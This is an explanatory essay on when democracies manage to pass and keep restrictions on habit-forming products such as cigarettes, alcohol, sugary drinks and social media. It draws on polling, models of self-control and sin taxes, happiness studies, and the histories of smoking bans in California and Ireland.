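# When democracies manage to restrict technologies that many voters enjoy

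## What it means to restrict a product people enjoy

Democratic governments often restrict products that many of their voters enjoy. They have banned smoking in bars, removed slot machines and taxed sugary drinks. Some of these rules lasted and came to seem ordinary. Others were repealed or hardly obeyed, or led to an illegal trade in the product. Political scientists, economists and public health researchers have proposed conditions that might explain the difference, but their proposals do not all agree.

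The products are habit-forming, meaning that past use increases people's desire to use them again, so that many people use them more than they say they want to. Cigarettes are the clearest example. Alcohol and gambling machines also fit, and sugary drinks arguably do. Good detective novels don't fit because, although they make people want to read another, few readers complain that they read too many.

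A restriction is a binding rule on a product's price, place of use, buyers' age, design, sale or possession.

| Kind of rule | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | What the buyer pays | The United Kingdom's levy on sugary soft drinks |
| Place | Where people may use the product | Bans on smoking in indoor public places |
| Age | Who may buy it | Laws against selling alcohol to minors |
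| Design | What it contains, how it looks or how it works | Rules on the ingredients of cigarettes |
| Sale | Whether anyone may sell it | The American ban on liquor sales from 1920 |
| Possession | Whether a person may have or use it | The Illinois cigarette ban of 1907, which covered use |

The severe rules in this list are not new. *Obesity, Courts, and the New Politics of Public Health* (Kersh and Morone, 2005) describes a long American practice of turning private conduct into a national problem, and dates the first state bans on cigarette sales to 1893. A ban on sale makes shopkeepers the offenders, while a ban on possession applies to customers, who may also be voters. The definition excludes limits on advertising because they leave the product as easy to buy as before.

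### Buying a product and voting on it

People can vote to restrict a product they buy, because a purchase only settles what one person does today, at today's price, while a vote concerns a rule that will bind everyone, including the voter, from some later date. A smoker can buy cigarettes and still want the government to make smoking rarer.

Some people who use a product also favor reducing its use. *A bitter taste* (Bhattacharya and Chami, 2023), a review of British polling for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, cites polls in which 43% of smokers backed the goal of cutting smoking below 5% of the population by 2030. A goal is easy to endorse, though, and this one doesn't specify which rule would achieve it. The review's gambling figures are more relevant. In a 2019 survey for the British gambling regulator, 60% of people agreed that anyone should have the right to gamble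 whenever they want, and 62% agreed that gambling should be discouraged, so at least 22% of the sample held both opinions.

But a majority for a limit can also consist mostly of people who never use the product. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand and found that support was highest among people who did not engage in the targeted behaviour. We therefore can't tell from a poll showing 60% support for a rule whether users want help or non-users want to interfere.

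Bhattacharya and Chami collected published polls on tobacco, alcohol, obesity and gambling from 2015 to 2023 and took a simple average of support for each type of measure. Advertising limits had the most support, at about 65%. Labelling, price regulation, limits on promotions, limits on who may buy and bans on smoking in particular places all averaged between 50% and 60%. Measures that protect children were especially popular. For example, 84% favoured a licence for tobacco sellers that they would lose for selling to children, while 4% opposed it, and 79% wanted to limit children's exposure to alcohol advertising on social media.

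Taxes were less popular, and would have been even less popular without tobacco taxes, which people mind less than the others. People mainly dislike new taxes. Around 65% of Britons call the existing tobacco tax fair and about 59% say the same of the alcohol tax, while newer proposals such as the sugar tax are less popular. Part of the resistance comes from distrust of the government's motives. Focus-group participants in *A community-based qualitative study of perspectives on alcohol public health interventions* suspected that the government taxed alcohol to raise money, and took it from people who were already struggling.

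The top measure in the British ranking does not restrict the product at all. Diepeveen and colleagues found the same pattern across their 200 studies. People accept the least intrusive measures most readily, and those are often the least effective. If that holds generally, the easiest rules to pass will tend to do the least.

These averages may be somewhat unreliable, because most of the polls came from polling companies or health campaigners, and wording changes the answers a good deal. In a poll paid for by the betting industry's trade body, 37% agreed and 39% disagreed that the government should in principle limit how much of their disposable income people can bet. In a poll paid for by a campaign group, 64% agreed with "affordability checks" to protect consumers who bet more than £100 a month. The two policies differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the 27-point gap in support.

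Bhattacharya and Chami also spoke to people who had worked on such laws in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Chile. They worried less about voters than about industry, newspapers and their own party colleagues, which is understandable because they dealt with those groups every day. Still, their accounts suggest that a popular rule can easily fail to become law.

### Four tests of success

Getting a law through is only the start, so "success" needs splitting up. A restriction can meet any of four tests:

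1. It passes. A legislature, or another body with the authority, adopts it in binding form.
2. It survives. Years later it remains in force, after court cases, changes of government and attempts at repeal.
3. The authorities enforce it. People who break the rule run a real risk of a penalty, and most people comply.
4. It reduces harm overall. Total harm is lower than it would have been without the rule.

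A restriction can pass years before it takes effect. The Scottish Parliament passed a minimum price for alcohol, but legal challenges from the Scotch Whisky Association, the distillers' trade body, delayed it for six years. Restrictions can also be weakened before they pass. The Irish cabinet agreed on a public health law for alcohol in 2013. When the law passed in 2018, it still included minimum pricing and warning labels, but it had lost much of what its sponsors intended on marketing and availability.

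Whether a restriction survives depends partly on what people think of it once they have lived with it, and their opinion beforehand is a poor guide to that. Every study in Diepeveen and colleagues' review that followed attitudes to smoking restrictions over time found that support grew, and after smoking bans began, the change was larger among smokers than among other people. Studlar and Cairney similarly observe in *Multilevel Governance, Public Health and the Regulation of Food* that the public never clamoured for tobacco rules but came to support them. Alcohol is an exception, since three studies in the Diepeveen review, from Canada, the United States and Australia, found that support for the more intrusive alcohol controls fell over the years.

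The harm test is the hardest to apply because it compares the harm under a rule with the harm that would have occurred without it, which nobody can observe. It must also account for substitution, which happens when users move to another product or supplier because a rule restricts the first. If drinkers switch from taxed beer to untested spirits from an illegal still, the harm from the spirits counts too. A rule has backfired if total harm is greater than it would have been had the government done nothing.

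### Harm to users and harm to bystanders

The sum also depends on whose harm it includes. Economists call harm that users do to their own future, and don't take into account when they choose, an internality. A smoker who has thought hard about lung cancer and still prefers to smoke bears serious harm, but has already weighed it in choosing. Only the neglected part counts, and sales figures don't show how large it is. Harm to people who did not choose the product, such as a barman who breathes other people's smoke at work, is called an externality.

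In a liberal democracy, a rule against harming bystanders is much easier to defend than one that protects users from themselves. National Affairs' *The Case for Prohibiting Vice* describes an influential school of legal thought that says the state should not interfere with a vice that harms, at most, the people who indulge in it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute on the opposite side of the argument, objects that a government that sets out to correct "individual failure" as well as market failure has no obvious place to stop.

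The line between harm to users and harm to others is not fixed, and campaigners work hard to move it. *Obesity and Public Policy* (Wellever 2004), a report for the Kansas Health Institute, starts from the philosopher John Dewey's idea that an act becomes a public matter when people not involved in it notice its indirect effects and want them controlled. It argues that obesity qualifies because thinner people in the same insurance pool pay part of the medical bill. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it applies to almost any risky habit wherever people share the cost of health care. Kersh and Morone report that it still sways politicians, since many who dismiss warnings about health respond to warnings about the budget.

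### Who gains, who pays and who organises

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed that the politics of a policy depend on how its costs and benefits are distributed. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* traces the scheme to the last chapter of his 1973 book *Political Organizations*, and notes that it concerns perceived costs and benefits. Costs and benefits can each fall on a few people or be spread over many, which gives four combinations. The names used for them below follow *Jim Wilson* (2012), a memoir by his former student Paul Quirk in The Regulatory Review, and most of the predictions follow Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980).

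| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides strike a bargain and keep trying to reopen it | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody publicises an evil and rallies the many against the few |
| Costs spread over many | Clientelist politics: a small group gains and keeps quiet about it | Majoritarian politics: little organised conflict, so beliefs about the proper scope of government carry more weight |

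Most restrictions on habit-forming products look entrepreneurial in Wilson's sense, because they impose large losses on a few makers and give small benefits to many people. Each maker has good reason to organise, while few of the people who would benefit gain enough to campaign. Wilson argued that the makers can still lose, as the car industry did in the 1960s when Congress passed safety laws despite its well-organised opposition. On his account, a crisis or a skilled politician can make up for the beneficiaries' lack of organisation. Legislators then have much to gain by attacking an evil, preferably one they can blame on a particular company. They also have little reason to compromise, because a compromise weakens the moral appeal that brought them support.

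This suggests a first hypothesis, that a restriction passes despite opposition from a concentrated interest when somebody gives the scattered beneficiaries a crisis or a villain. The British sugar levy fits it badly. The levy's costs fell first on a few drinks companies and its expected benefits were spread widely, but the closest thing it had to an entrepreneur avoided publicity. The people Bhattacharya and Chami interviewed said the measure was "snuck in" to the 2016 Budget without cabinet approval and with as little fuss as possible.

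The scheme has other gaps. Quirk points out that it ignores whether an issue divides the left from the right, which he thinks matters more than anything else in a polarised country. Gustavsson asks what the baseline is. Compared with having no rule, a slot-machine ban harms a few owners and benefits many people. Once the ban is in force, a proposal to lift it would benefit those owners and harm everyone else, so the same rule can change cells after it becomes law. Users are also hard to place. They lose a pleasure and may gain their health, so they belong both to the many who lose and to the many who benefit. How they see themselves could decide whether the fight is entrepreneurial or majoritarian.

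### How a private habit becomes a public problem

Before anyone can fight over a proposal, people have to think that the habit is the government's business. In a 2002 paper Kersh and Morone identified seven developments that had historically come before government interference in private habits. Wellever sets them out in order:

1. Social disapproval of the habit.
2. Medical evidence against it, with people ready to spread the findings.
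3. Self-help groups, whose limited success persuades others that users will not reform by themselves.
4. Demonisation of the user.
5. Demonisation of the industry.
6. A mass movement.
7. Interest groups that turn the movement's energy into specific proposals.

A second hypothesis is that restrictions should follow when most of these triggers are present. Wellever judged that about half were in place for American obesity in 2004, and thought that campaigners might manage to skip some. The fourth trigger looked doubtful because more than half of American adults were overweight. The same doubt applies to any product that a large share of voters enjoy, because they will not readily agree that they are the menace. Campaigners have to persuade them to blame the seller instead. Kersh and Morone say this happened with tobacco, whose politics changed when critics persuaded the public that the companies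 had lied.

Whom people blame for a problem also affects which remedies they consider. Advice and exercise are the natural response if people overeat because they lack willpower, but taxes and advertising rules become options if an industry engineers the overeating. Even when people blame an industry, legislation may not follow. Congress debated bold measures against the tobacco companies in the 1990s but enacted nothing significant, and the decisive $246 billion settlement came through the courts.

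Studlar and Cairney offer a shorter, rival list, also drawn from tobacco. Policymakers must see an urgent public health problem, health departments must take charge of it instead of industry-friendly ones, and politicians must have both the motive and the chance to act at the same time. Unlike the seven triggers, this list does not require a mass movement, and cases can help settle that disagreement.

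### The limits of comparing cases

Case studies provide only limited evidence. Kersh and Morone worked backwards from habits that governments ended up regulating. A fair test would also count habits that drew disapproval, medical warnings and a protest movement but no law, which are much harder to find because they left less evidence. Hindsight also affects how cases are coded, because a historian who knows that a ban passed and looks for a demonised industry will usually find one.

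There are also too few cases to test this many explanations. Seven triggers, each either present or absent, allow 128 combinations, and a dozen well-documented restrictions would cover less than a tenth of them. In practice, the conditions occur together. During the half-century in which tobacco rules tightened, smoking became less common, medical evidence accumulated, health agencies took over from trade departments and public support grew. Studlar and Cairney describe these changes as reinforcing one another, which makes it close to impossible to say how much each contributed. The cases are not independent either, since campaigners against obesity have deliberately copied the campaign against tobacco.

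Comparing cases is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. If a restriction passed without a mass movement behind it, a mass movement is not necessary. If every supposed condition was present and the rule still failed, those conditions are not sufficient. Neither finding shows how much a condition raises the odds of success, and either could be wrong if it depends on a misreading of one country's history.

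## Why users may vote for limits on their own use

Economists have an argument for why smokers might want the government to reduce smoking. It assumes that people give their own future too little weight when they choose, that they know this about themselves, that no private arrangement will stop them, and that a rule binding everyone will. Anyone for whom all four assumptions hold has a selfish reason to vote for limits on a product they buy every day.

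The argument applies to people whose judgment changes as the moment of choice gets close, not to smokers who have weighed the future harm and accept it. On Monday a smoker would rather not smoke on Friday, because the pleasure and the damage are both in the future and the damage is bigger. On Friday the pleasure is immediate and the damage is still years away, so he smokes. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005) call this a preference for immediate gratification and note that it can lead people to consume more than they themselves prefer.

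Many American smokers seem to fit the description. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, report that eight in ten said they wanted to quit. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. These figures support the first premise better than the second, because the students had weak self-control but had not noticed it. People who expect to quit on their own see no need for a law to make them.

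Haavio and Kotakorpi (2009), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, explain that private contracts would do little to limit a person's drinking. If his local shop agreed to sell him no more than six bottles a week, he could buy a seventh next door. So the limit has to cover every seller. In practice it has to cover every buyer too, because if only people with weak self-control paid a high tax, they would ask a friend who paid the low rate to buy for them. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest licences that people would buy in advance for the amount they plan to consume, but these would also fail unless the government could stop people reselling them.

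### A vote on a tax

Haavio and Kotakorpi turned the argument into a model of majority voting that represents each person's self-control as a number between 0 and 1, called beta (β). A person counts whatever happens today in full and multiplies everything later by β. If his β is 1, he gives the present no extra weight. If it is 0.5, he counts only half of the future harm when he buys.

But β discounts all future dates equally, so it does not affect how he compares one future date with another. When he thinks about next year's purchases, he weighs next year's pleasure against the later harm without the distortion. A tax he votes on today starts later, so the distortion does not affect his vote. The delay is essential because, as Haavio and Kotakorpi note, people voting on a tax for the current period only would all choose zero.

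An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a person who consumes x units gets 10 − x of enjoyment from a little more, that the producer's price is 1, and that each unit causes 4 of harm later. Leave out any other discounting. He keeps buying until the enjoyment only just covers the price plus the harm he counts:

10 − x = 1 + 4β

With a β of 0.5, the right-hand side is 3 and he buys 7 units. Asked in advance, he would count all of the harm, so the right-hand side would be 5 and he would want to buy 5 units. A tax of 2 would get him to buy 5, because it raises the price to 3 and he still counts 2 of the harm. In general, a voter's preferred tax is 4(1 − β), the harm he neglects.

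This assumes that the government refunds each voter's tax as a fixed sum that doesn't change if he buys less. He then has no reason to worry about what the tax costs him, and can think only about what it does to his habits. Five voters would want the following:

| β | Buys with no tax | Wants to buy | Preferred tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
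| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A majority vote settles on the median preferred tax, 1, because the three voters with the most self-control prefer it to any higher tax and the three with the least prefer it to any lower one. The best single tax for the five together is the average of their preferred taxes, 1.28, because each person's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the one he wants.

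The gap in this example comes entirely from the skewed spread of voters. Two people with serious problems raise the average but not the median. If the last voter's β fell from 0.25 to 0, he would want a tax of 4 and the average would rise to 1.48, but the vote would still produce a tax of 1. Even so, in the original example, a tax of 1 delivers about 95% of the benefit of the ideal tax.

Haavio and Kotakorpi give another reason why the vote usually sets the tax too low, which is that heavy users respond more to price. All five people in the example cut their purchases by one unit when the tax rises by one. If the two heaviest users cut theirs by two units instead, a tax would help them more than it hurt the others, and the best tax would be about 1.63. The median voter considers only his own interests and would still want a tax of 1. The vote can therefore produce too low a tax even when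 self-control problems are evenly spread.

Haavio and Kotakorpi's evidence for this comes from American drinkers in 1983. For the same percentage rise in price, a drinker at the 90th percentile cut back by about 2.6 times as much alcohol as the median drinker. But the data showed no response at the 95th percentile. Haavio and Kotakorpi point out that drinkers above that level are only 3% of adults, but those drinkers also need the most help.

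Real governments can't refund each voter exactly what he paid. If everybody receives an equal share of the revenue, the tax also moves money from heavy users to light ones. A voter with perfect self-control now has a reason to want a tax, and a heavy user has a reason to want a lower one than before. In the invented example these effects cancel exactly, and all five voters want 1.28. Even a smoker who wrongly believes he is about to quit would vote for the tax, since he expects to get back more than he pays.

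Haavio and Kotakorpi find that, in general, voters still tend to choose a tax below the best one. The gap is small when the product is mildly harmful and larger when it is very harmful. If a product is so harmful that nobody would plan to use it, the best tax would end all sales. But the majority who don't use the product would prefer a lower tax that keeps some people buying, because non-users share the tax revenue.

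Whether the median voter uses the product therefore matters a great deal. When Haavio and Kotakorpi wrote, 20% to 30% of people smoked in most European Union countries, while only about 15% of adult Europeans abstained from alcohol. Smokers who want to limit their own smoking are thus too few to form a majority for a cigarette tax. At most, weak self-control can explain why some smokers join non-smokers in supporting the tax or don't oppose it strongly. Drinkers could form a majority for an alcohol tax without any abstainers.

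### The case for taking choices at face value

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a rival theory, rational addiction, in 1988. As Gruber and Mullainathan explain it, each cigarette adds to a stock of addiction, which lowers the smoker's well-being later but increases his craving for the next cigarette. The smoker foresees this and weighs the future consistently. If smoking less would make him better off, he would already be smoking less, so a tax can only hurt him. Under this theory, the government may tax cigarettes to protect other people, but not to protect the smoker from himself.

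On this view, people's choices show what they want, while their answers to a pollster have no consequences for them and may show only what they think they ought to want. If a smoker says he wishes he could quit and then buys another pack, the purchase is better evidence of what he wants. The objection also applies to votes, because a single vote almost never decides an election and so has little more effect on the voter's life than a survey answer.

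Both theories predict that smokers will buy fewer cigarettes when the price rises, so sales figures can't show which is right. The theories differ on whether the smokers are better off afterwards.

### Whether smokers are happier when smoking gets harder

Gruber and Mullainathan tried to find out by matching Americans' reported happiness to the cigarette tax in their state. They used answers from 1973 to 1998 to a national survey in which people described themselves as very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. They did the same for Canadian provinces between 1985 and 1998.

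The researchers estimated each person's chance of being a smoker from age, income, education and similar facts. They then tested whether likely smokers became happier, compared with unlikely ones in the same state, when the tax went up. They couldn't just track the average happiness of smokers, because a tax changes who smokes. If the happiest smokers quit, the average among those who remain will fall even if the tax has harmed nobody.

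Each extra cent of cigarette tax reduced the share of likely smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada. Taxes on beer, petrol and general sales did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the effect didn't come from how the government spent the revenue.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. On these figures, a 50-cent tax would raise a likely smoker's happiness in the United States as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top quarter, and a 60% fall in smoking would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan admit that the effects are very large, but find them plausible given how badly smoking affects many smokers' lives.

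"Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier" also addresses the objection that people's answers to questions about happiness are unreliable. The answers are noisy, and people report less happiness if the interviewer has just asked about dating. But they also correlate with things that are harder to fake, such as blood pressure and how often a person smiles. For noise to produce the paper's result, it would have to change when a state changed its cigarette tax, and only among likely smokers. This answers the objection about noise fairly well, but something else could have changed for smokers in those states at the same time, such as rules on where they could smoke.

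In *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) tested prices and smoking bans together. They used 629,930 survey answers from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life on a four-point scale. The bans were introduced on 30 different dates, so the researchers could compare places that had just adopted a ban with places that didn't have one.

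Their result for prices was the opposite of the American one. A 50% rise in the price of cigarettes lowered life satisfaction by about 0.09 points for a person certain to be a smoker, and had no clear effect on non-smokers. Even when they followed Gruber and Mullainathan's methods as closely as possible, they found that likely smokers did not benefit from higher taxes. They can't explain the difference. One guess is that smoking carries more stigma in North America, so people there gain more by quitting. The European price result is what Becker and Murphy would expect.

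Smoking bans had no clear effect on the life satisfaction of likely smokers as a whole, but about 30% of smokers had tried to quit in the previous year and failed. Among the people who most resembled this group, a comprehensive ban raised life satisfaction by about 0.09 points, while higher prices seemed to lower it. When Odermatt and Stutzer allowed for existing trends in each group's satisfaction, the estimated benefit of a ban fell to about 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. They also know about attempts to quit only from what people told interviewers.

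If the difference between bans and prices is real, temptation may explain it. In a theory by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, a cue such as the sight of someone lighting up in a pub can put a smoker into a "hot" state, in which he will smoke at any price he can afford. At that moment a tax only takes his money, whereas a ban removes the cue. A smoker could therefore sensibly support a ban in pubs and oppose a tax. British polls fit this theory, since bans in particular places are more popular than new taxes, but people also dislike taxes for reasons unrelated to temptation.

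### Choosing a limit when it counts

People may say they want limits on their own use without meaning it, and the best way to find out is to offer them a limit and see whether they take it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

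Some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than participants who had not been offered them. This shows that social media use is a habit, but it does not contradict Becker and Murphy's theory, in which rational addicts also form habits.

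In the other half of the experiment, some participants could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. This is harder to explain as rational addiction, because a rational addict could put the phone down and would have no reason to pay for limits.

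From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that weak self-control, made worse by habit, accounts for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers walked them through setting a limit, which probably increased the number who did. A price of $4.20 for three weeks is 20 cents a day, which suggests that their wish for a limit was mild. The participants also kept underestimating how much they would use the apps, so the second premise, that people know their own weakness, is only partly true of them.

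The experiment also weakens the third premise. A private device worked, at least for people who had some help with it, and someone who can get a good limit from an app has less need of a law. Most of the tools already on phones let people override a limit at once, and few people use them, but that is a reason to make phone companies offer better tools, perhaps switched on by default. Because people differ so much, Allcott and colleagues suspect that broad, uniform rules would suit the problem less well than tools that people choose.

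Some products are collective traps, which people use because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had them. An app that limits a person's own use can't solve this problem. A student might, for example, want $50 to quit Instagram by herself, because her friends arrange everything there, but be willing to pay $10 to make it disappear for everyone. The usual way of measuring a product's value takes other people's use as given, so it would count a $50 benefit to her and leave out the harm Instagram does by making life worse for anyone who stays off it.

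In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had incentives to answer truthfully. By the usual measure, both platforms made the students better off. When they also counted the harm to people who stay off the platforms, the result was negative. Large shares of each platform's active users preferred that it did not exist.

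Becker and Murphy's objection has little force here. A student's use of Instagram shows only that she prefers using it to being the only one who doesn't. She may still want it to vanish, and may vote for a limit even if she has perfect self-control. College students are unusual, however, because they live close together and rely on a few apps for much of their social life, so the trap may be weaker for people in their fifties.

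### Whether a tax reaches the people who want help

A person can want a limit but not benefit from the one the government chooses. In *Sin Taxes and Self-Control*, Schmacker and Smed (2019) studied the effects of Denmark raising its tax on sugary soft drinks from 1.35 to 1.98 kroner a litre in January 2012 and abolishing it in 2014. They used grocery purchase records and answers to a self-control questionnaire from 1,278 households, which they split into two halves, one with higher self-control and one with lower.

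The half of households with less self-control knew they had a problem. They were 20 percentage points more likely than the other half to want to lose weight, and 11 points more likely to think they should eat less sugar. When Denmark raised its soft drink tax, shops raised prices by about 12.5%. Households with high self-control cut their purchases by 19%, while those with low self-control cut theirs by 1.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. When Denmark repealed the tax, both groups bought around 27% more. Butter purchases followed the same pattern under a separate Danish tax on saturated fat.

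Schmacker and Smed trace the difference to habit. Part of the reason to cut down on a habit-forming product when a tax arrives is that the habit will cost more in future, and people with low self-control pay less attention to the future. A follower of Becker and Murphy could argue instead that the half with low self-control simply like soft drinks more, as shown by their steady purchases, whatever they write on a questionnaire. To test this, Schmacker and Smed controlled for whether people said that tasty unhealthy food kept them from eating better, and the gap hardly changed. That check also relies on a survey answer, though the study measured actual purchases.

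If Schmacker and Smed are right, people with weaker self-control respond less to a tax, not more, as Haavio and Kotakorpi's voting model assumes. If the two voters with the weakest self-control in the invented example respond a tenth as much as the others, roughly the Danish ratio, the best tax falls to about 0.6, and the majority's choice of 1 is too high. Voters might also change their minds after living with the tax. Someone who hoped it would help him drink less, but who drinks the same amount and pays more, has little reason to defend it.

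Weak self-control is therefore most useful for explaining why smokers often come to support smoking bans once the bans are in force. A ban costs them little money and removes a temptation that many were already fighting. Weak self-control is much less useful for explaining why Denmark abolished its soft drink tax. Nearly half of the people in Schmacker and Smed's survey thought they should eat less sugar, but the government still abolished the tax, mainly to protect shops near the German border. Haavio and Kotakorpi's model leaves out this pressure because it assumes that voters cannot shop elsewhere.

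## Harm to bystanders and the ban on indoor smoking

Many smokers would like to smoke less, which may explain why they came to accept indoor smoking bans. But legislatures justified the bans on the ground that smoke injures bystanders.

The condition is harm to identifiable bystanders, such as a barmaid who breathes her customers' smoke. Taxpayers who fund a smoker's cancer treatment don't count, because each pays a tiny share and can't tell which smoker caused the cost. A diner who merely finds smoking disgusting doesn't count either, because if disgust were harm, the state could ban almost any habit that enough people disliked. In practice the motives are hard to separate, since a non-smoker who cares only about the smell of his coat can still vote for a ban and say it is to protect the barmaid's health.

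### From the smoker to the smoker's wife

In the early 1970s few people thought that non-smokers had any claim to clean air. The American Heart Association handed out cigarettes at its board meetings, according to *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), a history of Californian campaigns in which Glantz took part. Small groups of non-smokers began to campaign anyway. Arizona banned smoking in lifts, libraries and theatres in 1973, and Minnesota required separate smoking areas in restaurants and workplaces in 1975.

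In 1978 the polling firm Roper told the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, that nearly six in ten people, and nearly half of smokers, believed smoking was hazardous to non-smokers. Roper considered this belief more dangerous to the industry than health warnings or the loss of television advertising. The industry had survived those because they concerned only the harm smokers did to themselves.

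The public held this belief before there was much evidence that other people's smoke causes cancer. The best-known early evidence is Hirayama's 1981 Japanese study, *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, which followed 91,540 non-smoking wives aged 40 and over for 14 years. Each year, lung cancer killed 8.7 per 100,000 of those whose husbands smoked rarely or never, 14.0 of those whose husbands had quit or smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day, and 18.1 of those whose husbands smoked 20 or more. The wives of the heaviest smokers had about twice the risk of the first group, but this came to only about nine extra deaths a year per 100,000 women. Husbands' smoking had no apparent effect on their wives' risk of stomach cancer, which makes it less likely that smokers' households were just unhealthier in general.

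The tobacco industry commissioned a critique of Hirayama's study from the epidemiologist Nathan Mantel and publicised it in advertisements that reached an estimated 80% of Americans. *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* (Ong and Glantz) reports that the industry's own scientists had already concluded that Hirayama was right. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (Hong and Bero) documents the industry's attempts to produce a credible rival study.

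Other doubts were more serious. *Passive smoking*, an editorial from 1986, noted that most later studies had found a smaller effect than Hirayama had, with the risk rising by roughly 20% to 50%. Some of that increase could come from misreported smoking histories. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so if a few wives who had smoked told researchers that they never had, the researchers would wrongly attribute cancers caused by the wives' own smoking to their husbands' smoking.

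In a January 1993 review of the evidence, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Critics objected that the EPA had used a 90% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, which makes it easier for a small effect to count as statistically significant. Tobacco companies persuaded a federal judge to throw out the lung cancer findings in 1998, but an appeals court reversed his ruling in 2002, holding that courts could not review an advisory report of this kind.

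The courts therefore never settled the scientific question. Later research supports an effect of secondhand smoke on lung cancer, though usually a smaller one than Hirayama found. One study in *Second-Hand Smoke Exposure and Risk of Lung Cancer Among Nonsmokers*, a 2025 review of American research, found that lung cancer deaths were 20% higher among women whose husbands smoked.

### Bar staff as workers

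Hirayama's subjects breathed smoke at home, and few legislators wanted to send inspectors into homes. Workplaces were easier to regulate because governments already had workplace safety laws. Bar staff also had an unusually strong claim to protection, since they had to change jobs to avoid the smoke, while customers could drink elsewhere. Weber, Bagwell and colleagues, in *Long term compliance with California's Smoke-Free Workplace Law among bars and restaurants*, cite research showing that bartenders in single-room bars breathed almost ten times as much smoke as those in restaurants and bars with several rooms.

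Some employers replied that the staff had consented. A Californian bar owner interviewed for *Implementation of a workplace smoking ban in bars* (Montini and Bero, 2008) pointed out that his staff had taken the job when every bar allowed smoking. If that counts as consent, bar staff are not bystanders and the condition fails. But safety law doesn't usually accept this argument, so a factory owner can't leave a blade unguarded just because the workers knew about it when they took the job.

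Smoking bans in bars seem to have won more support when presented as a matter of workers' rights, although bar workers could hardly have a smoke-free workplace without smoke-free bars. Thomson and Wilson (2006), in *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*, report that in 2004, the year New Zealand's ban began, 56% of the public supported smoke-free bars, while 81% supported bar workers' right to a smoke-free workplace.

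### California's bars

Terry Friedman, a member of the California state assembly, introduced a bill to ban smoking in indoor workplaces in December 1992. He gave workers' compensation claims as his main reason. The state's compensation fund had awarded $85,000 to a restaurant worker who had a heart attack and whose only known risk factor was the smoke at work. The legislature passed the bill in 1994, and the ban took effect in most workplaces in 1995 and in bars in January 1998.

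The tobacco industry and groups it sponsored, such as the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, said the law would cost bars and restaurants money. Just before the bar ban began, The Spokesman-Review reported that critics predicted it would be unenforceable and financially disastrous. *The new battleground* (Magzamen and Glantz, 2001) reports that the industry lobbied to delay the ban and then encouraged bars to disobey it, while health groups defended it as a worker safety measure.

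At first, the critics were partly right about enforcement. Weber and colleagues measured compliance through unannounced evening inspections in Los Angeles County. In 1998, inspectors found no customers smoking in 92% of bars attached to restaurants but in only 46% of freestanding bars. By 2002, the figures had risen to 98.5% and 76%. About half of the freestanding bars still wanted the law repealed, and these bars were much more likely than the others to let people smoke.

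The fine was $100 for a first violation and $500 for a third within a year, which a busy bar could treat as an expense. The 28 bar owners Montini and Bero interviewed were more likely to comply if they had a patio for smokers and if competing bars also obeyed. Because the law was justified as protecting workers, it didn't cover bars without employees. One owner opened a bar with two former employees, and the three of them did all the work themselves and let people smoke.

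The predictions about trade were less accurate. *The case for clean indoor air* quotes the state health department, which concluded after three years of sales tax data that the economic fear had "proved groundless." The department was hardly neutral, since it had campaigned for compliance, but *Tribal casinos in California* also reports no long-term loss to bars and restaurants.

The health evidence from California is thin. A study of 53 San Francisco bar staff found that their breathing improved soon after the ban, but it had no comparison group and no laboratory measure of how much smoke they had breathed.

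### Ireland's workplaces

Ireland provided a better test because its ban covered a whole country and stopped at a land border. Studlar (2015), in *Punching Above Their Weight through Policy Learning*, traces the ban to a parliamentary committee that held 13 hearings, visited the United States and Canada, and recommended a workplace ban in 1999. A second committee report called for a ban in all pubs to protect staff health. Micheál Martin, the health minister, took up the proposal, and by October 2003 the whole trade union movement was campaigning for it. Luke Clancy, a doctor who helped lead the campaign, told Hot Press that a key fact was that "bar staff were workers too" (*Smoking when giving up became a craze*).

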